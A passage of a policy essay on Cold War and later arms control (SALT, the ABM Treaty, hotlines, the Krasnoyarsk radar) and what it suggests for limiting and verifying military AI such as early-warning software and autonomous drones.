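Eight years later, the United States and Russia were still arguing over liability for damage. A leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), describes a day of talks in Moscow. When the Russians asked what kind of damage the Americans had in mind, the Americans suggested a drunken visitor destroying computers, an accident in the car park, or a design defect that made a terrorist attack worse. The Russian lawyers were willing to agree that the two governments would not sue each other. But they wanted American contractors to carry insurance and remain subject to Russian law, because they couldn't justify immunity to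 their parliament.

The lawyers resolved much of the disagreement in one day, so taxes and liability alone probably don't explain the failure. Alberque and colleagues point to a larger dispute about missile defence. The George W. Bush administration gave missile defence priority over the centre, and Russia refused to carry out a related agreement on launch notices while the United States advanced its plans for missile defence in Europe. Talks continued under Obama, but the two sides abandoned them after Russia violated a treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. By then the memorandum's initial ten-year term had expired.

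The Y2K centre avoided most of these problems. Everyone faced the same deadline, and nobody could postpone it. The centre used an American base and American data, so it raised no questions about Russian taxes, courts or military secrets. It was also temporary, so neither government had to worry much about setting a precedent. But the features that made the permanent centre harder to build would also have made it more useful. Two-way data would have shown each side what the other was seeing, and a centre that operated every day could have dealt with unexpected false alarms.

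### Thinner agreements with China

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998, and they agreed on another between their defence ministries in 2008. Calls on the second must be requested 48 hours in advance, except in emergencies. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 obliges the two armed forces to meet every year to discuss safety at sea, but requires little else. China refused to use the Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model, arguing that this would imply the two countries were adversaries.

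In 2014 and 2015, the United States and China adopted similar but non-binding rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. However, China won't apply them in parts of the South China Sea where it claims sovereignty, which are among the places where the two forces are most likely to collide.

The hotlines have a poor record in crises. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, US officials struggled for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts. In August 2022 Beijing cut off defence contacts over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023 it declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The two armed forces resumed regular talks only after Biden and Xi met that November.

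Alberque and colleagues give two explanations. The Communist Party wants political control over any direct communication with the United States, so a Chinese officer may lack the authority to answer. Beijing also fears that safer encounters would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. That fear has some logic, since the risk of collision probably keeps some ships and aircraft away, but it gives China a reason to leave encounters somewhat dangerous.

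In 2009 China and Russia agreed to notify each other of certain launches of ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km, at least 24 hours ahead, and to confirm them afterwards. Russia wanted the agreement because China usually tests its missiles to the north or north-east, towards Russian territory. The duty to notify depends on the direction of the launch, so it covers Chinese launches to the north but not to the south. Each side may also skip the advance notice for two launches a year. These exceptions probably made the agreement easier to accept, but they mean that a launch without notice isn't necessarily suspicious. The agreement has been extended until December 2030.

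Alberque and colleagues suggest that China has avoided a similar agreement with the United States partly because American intelligence might learn from launch notices when to watch. But China warned Washington and several other governments before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and ECFR reports that it gave notice of another Pacific test in 2026. China therefore doesn't object to launch notices in principle, but it does seem to object to being obliged to give them to the United States.

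### Applying the agreements to AI

Everyone knew when the millennium bug would appear, which is unusual for a software fault. A trained classifier could fail at any time, so a centre that opens for two weeks would be little help. A partial exception is the day a country puts new warning software into service, because that country, at least, knows the date in advance.

The table applies the existing US-Russian agreements to five possible AI incidents.

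| Incident | Existing duty | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Warning software mistakes sunlight for a missile | Report unidentified objects (1971) | The software has identified the object, wrongly |
| An outsider feeds false data to a warning system | Report signs of interference (1971) | Officers have to notice the interference |
| An uncrewed boat rams a destroyer | Avoid collisions (1972) | The agreement's definition of a ship requires a crew |
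| An underwater drone hits a missile submarine | None in the 1972 agreement | The United States kept submarine encounters out |
| Planning software advises a leader to strike | None | Nobody outside can see it happen |

The 1972 agreement was written for ships and aircraft with people in command. It defines a warship as one under a commissioned officer, with a crew under naval discipline, and covers only manned aircraft. Read literally, it would not have protected the American drone that a Russian fighter struck over the Black Sea in 2023. Some of its rules, such as not aiming lights at a ship's bridge, would be easy to program into an uncrewed boat. Others require judgement, such as the rule that aircraft commanders use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's ships.

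Yearly reviews could work quite well for uncrewed vessels. A boat can record everything it detected and did, and a navy can correct a mistake in every boat with one update. But the next update may bring the mistake back, or introduce a new one, before the officers meet again.

The hotline was useful only in crises that moved slowly. The two leaders sent 20 messages in the six days of the 1967 war. A president who has between two and seven minutes to respond to a missile warning could hardly write a message, have it translated and wait for a reply. The 1987 centres are better suited to such a warning, because their staff are always on duty and can use messages prepared in advance. But a duty officer could not reassure Moscow about an American system without first hearing from the people who run it.

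Governments may also be reluctant to admit a mistake even when they know what happened. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 km into Pakistan and crashed. The two countries had hotlines, but according to Alberque and colleagues, India didn't use them and took 48 hours to acknowledge the accident. India and Pakistan's agreement on launch notices doesn't cover cruise missiles. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate.

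## What did the SALT and ABM agreements limit, and what did they miss?

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to limit their main nuclear weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. People often call the two SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. The negotiators limited things that satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, even though the United States was already testing missiles that could carry several. Both arsenals then grew enormously.

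### From Glassboro to Moscow

By 1966 the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, according to FAS. Lyndon Johnson and Alexei Kosygin discussed limits at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967 but settled nothing. That September the United States announced a "thin" missile defence, which it said was mainly to counter the small missile force that China might build. In July 1968 Johnson announced that talks would begin. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia the next month, and the talks didn't open until 17 November 1969, in Helsinki, when Richard Nixon was president.

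Rough nuclear parity made a deal possible. The United States had stopped adding land-based missiles at 1,054 while the Soviet Union kept building, and neither side could hope to destroy enough of the other's weapons to escape retaliation. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, telling senators that more nuclear power no longer necessarily meant more usable political strength.

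Moscow wanted to limit missile defences first and offensive missiles later, which would have let it finish its missile build-up. Some American experts also favoured this order, because neither side would need more missiles if there were no defences to overcome. Nixon insisted on limiting both together, and used Safeguard, a planned American missile defence with up to 12 sites, as a bargaining chip.

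*Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, uses Nixon's secret recordings to reconstruct what happened next. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger privately offered the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a limit on defences in return for a freeze on new land-based missiles. On 20 May both governments announced that they would conclude the two agreements together. The secretaries of state and defence and the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, had learned of this back channel only the day before.

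The secrecy caused confusion. A transcript in the Office of the Historian's *155. Editorial Note* records Kissinger complaining to Dobrynin that Smith's Soviet counterpart in Vienna, Vladimir Semenov, had started accepting a proposal Smith had never heard of. After the May announcement, the Soviet delegation said it would discuss the missile freeze only once the treaty on defences was finished. The back channel broke the deadlock, but the delegations still needed another year to settle radar sizes, silo dimensions and dates. A deal between leaders on "human control" would need similar work by people who understand the software.

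Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

### What the agreements counted

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. Each could add submarine launch tubes up to a ceiling, but only by retiring older launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
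|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launch tubes | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The silo figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The agreement itself doesn't give them, and Kieninger puts the Soviet figure at 1,607.

The two sides also failed to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, although they had banned converting light-missile silos into heavy ones. The American delegation announced its own definition and said it expected Moscow to take it into account. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced, and argued correctly that it had never accepted the American definition. Bessent's account of what Xi accepted in Shenzhen about AI is similarly one-sided.

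The *ABM Treaty* (1972) banned missile defence of a whole country. Each side could defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptors at each, until a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one area. The treaty also banned missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Each country stayed vulnerable to retaliation, so the other had less need for more missiles.

Radars were harder to limit because the same radar might warn of an attack or guide interceptors. They were also the slowest part of a national defence to build, so a suspicious radar could give years of notice that a country was building one. Negotiators therefore restricted new early-warning radars to each country's borders, facing outward, where they could detect an attack but were poorly placed to help defend the interior. In other locations, the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972)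 generally capped a modern radar's average power multiplied by its antenna area at 3 million watt-square metres. A radar with a 100-square-metre antenna could emit at most 30 kilowatts on average. Radars for tracking objects in space were exempt.

Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide weapons from them. Without this promise, a country could have blinded the satellites checking its compliance.

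The treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries could privately discuss doubtful cases and supply information voluntarily. It began work after a memorandum of December 1972. According to an official American account in Fredsakademiet's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, every Soviet activity that the United States questioned there either stopped or was satisfactorily explained. A similar commission could be useful for military AI, because much suspicious behaviour by software will have an innocent explanation, though voluntary information might not be enough to confirm that explanation.

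Agreed Statement D dealt with technology that did not yet exist. If either country developed defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, the two would discuss specific limits on them. This meant the negotiators didn't have to describe unknown weapons, but it required the two countries only to discuss limits, not to agree on any. In 1985 the Reagan administration argued that the statement left the United States free to develop and test space-based lasers. Smith rejected this reading, since the treaty already banned developing and testing space-based defences. A similar clause for AI would need to specify what each side may do during the discussions.

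### The missiles with many warheads

A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) can send several warheads to different targets. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968. They were a cheap way to add warheads without digging more silos, and they could overwhelm the defences around Moscow with too many warheads to intercept.

They also made a first strike more attractive. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker can destroy only half of the enemy's missiles, even by firing all of its own. If each carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. The country attacked could still retaliate from submarines, but each country would have a reason to fire its land-based missiles before it lost them.

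Verification was an obstacle to banning missiles with multiple warheads. A satellite can photograph a silo but can't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Radar can detect a missile releasing several warheads in a flight test, so a test ban would have been the simplest ban to check. It would have worked best before either country had finished testing. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, points out that the year's delay after the invasion of Czechoslovakia allowed the United States to complete successful tests, five years ahead of the Soviet Union.

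In April 1970 each government proposed a ban that suited itself. Washington wanted to ban testing and deployment, with inspectors on Soviet territory. Moscow wanted to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let its engineers catch up, and nobody could have checked the factories. An American advisory committee urged the government to try harder for a ban. In a document published by the National Security Archive, it complained that the United States had not yet made an offer that gave either side the minimum assurance it needed against cheating.

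The American lead was probably the larger obstacle. Kieninger reports that Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the United States would keep its advantage in warheads throughout the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. His deputy estimated that the permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. These missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads, so MIRVs, which had given the United States its lead, came to threaten American silos.

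By then, the United States would have had to concede more to get a limit on MIRVs. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger described to Nixon one option in which the United States would give up MIRVs on 200 more of its missiles to stop all Soviet MIRV deployment on land-based missiles. Some officials thought this was too large a concession.

On 3 December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" (*MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009). The arms control analyst Michael Krepon replied in Arms Control Wonk (2016) that Kissinger and the other main participants had known very well what would happen. Krepon's case is strong, because Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons free would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

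Trump's preference for keeping American work on AI from China while the United States is ahead resembles Kissinger's reasoning, though China may not catch up as the Soviet Union did. Even so, a country negotiating from a lead should ask whether it would accept its rival having the same freedom five years later.

### Counting a missile by its tests

SALT II, which Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter signed on 18 June 1979, dealt with the hidden warheads by counting missiles according to type. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) presumed that if a country had ever tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type carried them. It also counted every launcher of a type that had held or fired a MIRVed missile.

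Each country could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers combined, falling to 2,250 in 1981. No more than 1,320 of these could be bombers with long-range cruise missiles or launchers for MIRVed missiles, and no more than 820 could be launchers for land-based MIRVed missiles.

The method deliberately overcounted missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine, some silos held single-warhead missiles but looked much like silos for MIRVed ones, so the treaty counted them all as MIRVed. The Soviet Union lost some of its allowance this way, but the United States no longer had to guess what was inside each silo.

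The negotiators applied similar reasoning to aircraft. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers that looked like its Myasishchev bombers, and agreed to make them visibly different in ways that showed they couldn't do a bomber's job. Under the treaty, unarmed drones didn't count as cruise missiles if their external design set them apart, and neither side could convert them into long-range cruise missiles.

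Applied to autonomous weapons, the counting rule would treat every boat of a model as autonomous once a navy had tested one that attacked without an operator. The boats' software could then change without affecting the count. But foreign sensors can track a missile test across thousands of kilometres, and they would miss a test of targeting software in a simulator. The rule might also count nearly every drone, because many models could run such software.

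### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report from the CIA's archive, described it as 479 feet long, more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointing north-east across Soviet territory. Experts quoted in the report feared that the radar could guide interceptors defending Soviet missile fields.

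The Soviet government claimed that the radar tracked objects in space, which would have exempted it from the siting rule. But in an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward.

In August 1988 the Soviet diplomat Viktor Karpov privately offered to strip the radar of everything except its space-tracking functions, according to the Office of the Historian's *277. Editorial Note*. The United States wanted it dismantled. The two countries' meeting that month broke up, and Washington declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible while the radar stood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

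Mikhail Gorbachev wanted such an agreement and gave way. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the US secretary of state in September 1989 that the installation was an early-warning radar, which the Soviet Union had put there for convenience and to save money. The next month he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by modernising its radars in Greenland and England.

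If Shevardnadze was right about the radar's purpose, the American experts' worst fear was mistaken, but the United States was still right about the violation. The treaty's rule covered where a radar stood and which way it pointed, so Washington didn't have to prove what the Soviet Union meant to do with it. A rule against radars "intended for missile defence" would have been much harder to enforce. For the same reason, a rule that keeps uncrewed vessels out of certain waters would be easier to enforce than one that forbids them to hunt missile submarines.

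Finding the radar was much easier than getting it removed. Moscow took six years to admit the violation, and the Standing Consultative Commission didn't settle the dispute. The Soviet Union dismantled the radar because its new leader wanted something the United States could withhold.

### Did SALT slow the race?

Kieninger argues that SALT I spurred the arms race. Limits on launchers made it more attractive to put more warheads on each, and the agreement led the Nixon administration to spend more on strategic weapons. According to *Easing The Tensions*, the United States and the Soviet Union added 12,000 warheads over the next decade. Critics on the American right complained instead that Nixon had let the Soviet Union keep more missiles.

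Kissinger answered the second complaint in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that the American totals matched what the Pentagon had chosen long before the talks, and that the United States kept a large lead in warheads and aircraft. This is a good reply to the claim that SALT weakened the United States, but it also implies that the United States gave up little by accepting the freeze.

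Critics go too far when they say SALT caused the growth in warheads, because the United States began testing MIRVs more than a year before the talks opened. Without an agreement, both countries could have added warheads and launchers. They might also have built large missile defences, and then more warheads to overcome them. The ABM Treaty prevented most of that for 30 years. The United States opened its one permitted site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it the next year, but stayed in the treaty until 2002. Critics have a stronger case that SALT failed to stop MIRVs, the most dangerous new weapon of its time, when a ban was still feasible.

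The United States never ratified SALT II, but it and the Soviet Union both honoured the treaty's terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### Linkage and the end of détente

Nixon and Kissinger saw SALT as part of détente, the easing of US-Soviet tension from the late 1960s to the late 1970s. Garrity and Mahan explain that the two men wanted to give Soviet leaders a stake in peaceful relations, so that Moscow would avoid adventures elsewhere. Nixon and Kissinger also used progress in one negotiation as leverage in another, a tactic called linkage. Kissinger was prepared to delay talks on Berlin's status to get progress on SALT, and he used the American opening to China to pressure Moscow.

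This may have helped in the short run, since the Soviet Union accepted the link between missiles and defences. But arms control did not lead to restraint elsewhere. Moscow continued to support its allies in the developing world, including in Angola and Ethiopia, and saw this as compatible with détente. Congress tied trade to the emigration of Soviet Jews, and Moscow rejected the terms. *The Detente Dilemma*, an extract from Kissinger's memoirs in Time, blames the trouble over SALT II on America's "bitter domestic divisions" and on a Soviet decision that the time wasn't right. Kissinger had a motive to look for causes other than his own choices on MIRVs. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II.

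Linkage therefore set back arms control twice. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks while the United States was testing MIRVs, and the invasion of Afghanistan stopped a treaty that would have limited them. Neither setback got Soviet troops to leave. Elected politicians find it hard to separate arms control completely from other disputes, though, because voters may not accept a deal with a government that has just invaded its neighbour. Linkage worked better with the Krasnoyarsk radar, where the United States tied one arms control problem to another and the Soviet leadership could fix the problem by demolishing the radar.

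Disputes over Taiwan or Ukraine, which have already interrupted nuclear talks, could easily disrupt rules for AI in early warning too. The rules would be safer if they were handled in a separate working channel, like the yearly naval meetings.

### Three powers and a new missile defence

Nixon and Brezhnev could bargain over two roughly equal arsenals, although other countries' forces already made the comparison harder. In May 1972 the Soviet Union claimed the right to build more submarines if America's NATO allies did. The United States rejected the claim, and the binding text did not cover the dispute.

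China's smaller arsenal makes the problem harder. A freeze on stockpiles would hold China at about a sixth of the American level, while an equal ceiling at the American level would let it grow sixfold. A freeze on silos and mobile launchers might suit Beijing better, if Kristensen and Korda are right that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. The United States would then have fewer launchers but more warheads than China, much as it did against the Soviet Union in 1972, and American critics would probably raise the same complaints they did about SALT I.

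In January 2025 Trump ordered a missile defence of the whole United States, later called Golden Dome, against attacks from major powers as well as smaller ones. In May he put the cost at $175 billion. The plan includes interceptors in space. The ABM Treaty would have banned both the nationwide defence and the space-based interceptors, but the United States is no longer bound by it.

Even a modest missile defence would affect China more than Russia. If an American first strike destroyed 95% of each country's stockpile, China would have 31 warheads left and Russia 220. A defence that stopped 31 warheads would block China's entire retaliation but only a seventh of Russia's. To get 31 warheads through that defence after the same strike, China would need 62 survivors and therefore a stockpile of 1,240, twice its present size. China can't know in advance how well Golden Dome will work, so it may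 build extra warheads against a defence that turns out to be poor.

The 1971 deal suggests a possible trade in which the United States would limit Golden Dome and China would limit its build-up. Safeguard gave Nixon leverage because Moscow took it seriously and he was willing to give most of it up, but Trump has presented Golden Dome as something he intends to finish.

Golden Dome would also make human control harder. Interceptors in space work best while a missile's motors are burning, which lasts about three to five minutes. Satellites need about a minute of that to report a launch, and the interceptor needs time to reach its target. That leaves a person very little time to approve each shot, so designers will be tempted to let the system fire unless somebody stops it. Shooting down a real missile would save lives, but firing on a Chinese or Russian space rocket by mistake could start the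 crisis that the defence was supposed to prevent.

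## What can be verified when the weapon is partly software?

The SALT limits relied on missile silos staying in place, so that a satellite could photograph one and find it there again a month later. By contrast, a weapon's owner can copy, hide or change its software within minutes. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise control remotely.

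An inspector might need to establish four different things about such a system:

| | Armed drone | Missile-warning software |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Does the country have this drone, and how many? | Has it installed AI in its warning centre? |
| Capability | Could the drone attack without an operator? | Could the software pass on an alarm without an officer? |
| Configuration | Is that function switched on today? | Does an officer have to approve alarms today? |
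| Actual use | Did a person approve this attack? | Did an officer check this alarm against other data? |

Establishing one of these often doesn't establish the next. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. According to Kallenborn, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency accepted that Turkish drones could have this capability but denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 this way.

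Configuration is especially hard to verify. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to refuse to let inspectors read a weapon's control program. Even if they agreed, they could upload a different version after the inspectors left. He concludes that it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon can't attack by itself.

Verification doesn't have to catch every violation, though. *AI Verification* (2021) quotes a more practical test from Paul Nitze, who served on the American SALT delegation: a country should be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator any benefit. A secret battleship would take years to build, which leaves plenty of time to respond, but a secret software update could matter the same day.

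### Proof that gives too much away

Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time could verify almost any limit on weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that countries seldom agree to this because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal other secrets, which the inspecting country could use in a war.

In their model, one country is tempted to arm secretly while another watches it. In each period, secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't yet succeeded, the other country detects the attempt with probability τ. S is what the deal saves the two countries compared with its collapse, and G is what the cheater gains by succeeding instead of facing punishment. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, cheating doesn't pay if:

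[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 30, k is 0.5 and a period is a month. If cheating has a 5% chance of succeeding each month, the other country needs only about a 5% chance of detecting it. If cheating has a 20% chance of succeeding, the other country needs a 44% chance of detecting it. Software that a country can install quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring than a warship.

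Monitoring also has an upper limit, because beyond some point the inspectors learn so much that their government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. If that point came at a 30% chance of detection, only the first of the two deals in the example would be possible.

Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see inside them. But he also lived there, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Similarly, a country that keeps inspectors out of its warning centres might be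 complying with the rules.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. For the 1987 treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, it devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. The sensor could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Cryptographers hope to design similar checks for software.

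Coe and Vaynman suggest two other ways to ease the problem. A neutral organisation could carry out the inspections and report only whether a country was complying, but both sides would have to believe that it was free of spies, and the CIA reportedly infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq. Better satellites could make some inspections unnecessary. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) questions this second remedy, because information that helps to monitor an agreement can also be useful in a war. A satellite that can follow mobile missile launchers closely enough to count them can also help to destroy them.

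The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that spending can't all be attributed to the problem with inspections. The American lead in MIRVs, for instance, was also an obstacle to a ban.

Coe and Vaynman argue that countries with good enough monitoring don't need to trust each other, but Uppsala University (2026) argues that verification requires mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that this moment passed after the Cold War. The 1987 treaty gives each view some support. The factory sensor reduced the need for trust, but Soviet leaders also had to decide that their generals' objections to inspections were mostly about hiding waste and incompetence.

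### When the forbidden version looks like the permitted one

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classified 24 military technologies by how widely armed forces and the economy use them and how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian versions. Wide use makes inspections riskier because inspectors see many things that the agreement doesn't cover. The table gives examples from the study.

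| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships: limits that intelligence services could check |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Recent drones and cyber weapons: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone". Space technology moved into it in the 1970s, when spacecraft that could dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it. During the 1978 and 1979 talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the Shuttle civilian but struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify that it wasn't a weapon. The talks failed, although the two countries signed SALT II in the same period.

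Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT after an attempt to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe instead think nuclear missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the superpowers moved the missiles into silos while space rockets stayed on large, well-known launch pads. Both explanations could be partly right, but neither offers much hope for verifying limits on software.

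Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, and recommend rules about how countries use it instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that under such rules, others can respond only after a violation has done its damage. Their prediction is an extrapolation, because they excluded technologies that are only components of weapons from their data, and much military AI is a component. It is still plausible, given how many military and civilian systems use AI.

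Secrecy can also delay rules until a technology is already in use. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper revised in May 2026, Canfil (2019) argues that countries keep new technology secret to stop it from spreading, but secrecy also makes it hard to judge who is ahead. By the time the leader discovers a rival is catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. Early limits therefore appeal only to unusually far-sighted governments that expect to lose their lead soon.

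Perry World House, citing a 2026 article by Canfil, adds that governments want to keep their options open while a technology is new. It considers this a real obstacle to agreements on AI but thinks people often overstate such obstacles. Because much military AI has commercial origins, some standards and methods for testing it are already public, and an agreement could refer to them without exposing a classified programme.

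### Early warning or autonomous weapons?

Early-warning software is harder to verify than autonomous weapons. To prove that its software follows a rule, a country might have to reveal what its sensors can detect, what confidence level triggers an alarm, and where the data goes next. An enemy could use this to design an attack that the software would miss. Revealing how one model of drone recognises tanks would usually do much less harm.

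Missile warning is a specialised military task, so Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning might suggest that inspections would be tolerable, as they are for nuclear fuel plants. But a warning centre is connected to a country's nuclear command, so inspecting it could reveal more about the rest of the country's armed forces than inspecting a fuel plant would. Coe and Vaynman's argument about neighbouring secrets is therefore more relevant. Unlike inspectors at a fuel plant, those at a warning centre would also have to distinguish a permitted program from a forbidden one on the same military computer.

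Drones are in the dead zone, but they leave evidence, because armies fly them in public, lose them in large numbers and recover each other's wreckage. The war in Ukraine therefore gives governments regular information about their rivals' progress, which reduces the secrecy that Canfil describes. Governments have no comparable view of each other's warning software, so a country might not know whether it had a lead to protect.

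Even if a weapon is visible, states may not limit it early. In 2024, Altmann thought a preventive ban was still possible because weapons that search an area for targets by themselves weren't yet in general use, but he warned that this opportunity might close within a few years.

### What inspectors could check without reading code

**Numbers and types.** Inspectors can count armed drones and look for bomb bays or attachment points under the wings. The Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, already requires countries to exchange photographs of their main types of conventional weapon, and Altmann would like a similar exchange for uncrewed weapons. A count can show how many drones a country has at the inspected sites, but not how many of them are set to attack by themselves. Counting is also impractical for small drones, of which Russia and Ukraine have each fielded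 more than a million.

Inspectors at a base can compare the number of drones with the number of control stations. A hundred attack drones and five consoles would suggest that operators couldn't approve every attack if all the drones flew at once. But some of the drones might be spares, or some operators might work somewhere else. Even with a hundred consoles, a country could still let the drones attack without approval.

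**Tests and exercises.** If an observer sees a swarm split into many groups that respond to surprises faster than people could direct them, that is good evidence of autonomy, though not necessarily of autonomous attack. Kallenborn warns that drones following pre-programmed routes can look similar, so their reaction to something unexpected is more useful evidence than their number. An exercise without any sign of autonomy proves little, because the country may have switched the function off for the day or tested it in a simulator.

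**Communication links.** A drone with no way to receive commands can't wait for an operator's approval, so Kallenborn considers wreckage without a receiver strong evidence that the drone operated autonomously. However, the drone might have flown to coordinates that a person had chosen. Listening for radio signals during an attack is less reliable. A signal might carry only video back to the operator, and some drones in Ukraine need no radio link because they receive commands through a long optical fibre.

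Kallenborn also thinks the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence against autonomy. This seems too confident, because Israel's Harpy drone, which searches for radar signals and dives at their source, dates from before such chips were common.

Inspectors could check whether a nuclear command system's warning computers are physically separate from its launch equipment. If they are, a fault in the warning software can't fire a missile directly, whatever code the computers are running. Rewiring a bunker also takes longer than updating a program. But inspectors could overlook a hidden connection, and no nuclear power is likely to show a rival how its launch orders travel. Separation also wouldn't stop a false alarm from persuading a leader to order an attack.

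Storing warheads apart from missiles, as China did for decades, is easier to check from outside, because crews need vehicles and time to bring them together. Separate storage gives leaders more time to discover that an alarm is false, but it prevents launch on warning. The United States and Russia would be unlikely to accept it for all their missiles, and a satellite could miss warheads that crews had already moved.

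**Staffing and two-person procedures.** In an American missile control centre, two officers have to act together to launch, and the controls are too far apart for one person to operate. Visitors could check the layout of the room, look at duty rosters and watch a drill. This would show that a country had a two-person procedure and people trained to follow it, but not that a normal night shift worked the same way. Both officers could also believe the same false alarm if they rely on the same screen.

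**Records after an incident.** Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013 that armed forces record every attack by an uncrewed weapon, including what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands sent. The country would keep the recording and, if asked, hand it to an international organisation months later, with a cryptographic check that nobody had altered it. The version published by ICRAC (2018), a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, requires proof that a human was in the loop. A human on the loop wouldn't be enough.

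The organisation wouldn't need to examine every attack. If 5% of the recorded attacks broke the rule, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But a country could leave its forbidden attacks out of the records, and perhaps only wreckage, witnesses or videos would reveal them. A genuine recording could also show an operator approving 40 targets in a minute, which would prove that a human was present but not that the human had judged each target. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study systematically how countries could cheat.

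A nuclear power could release similar records after a false alarm, showing what its officers saw and how long they took to reject the warning. This would help other countries judge whether its procedures worked. But Vaynman and Volpe's objection to rules about behaviour is much more serious for nuclear warning, because if a country responded to a false alarm with a nuclear strike, a record of the mistake would be little use after the war.

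### Promises that nobody checks

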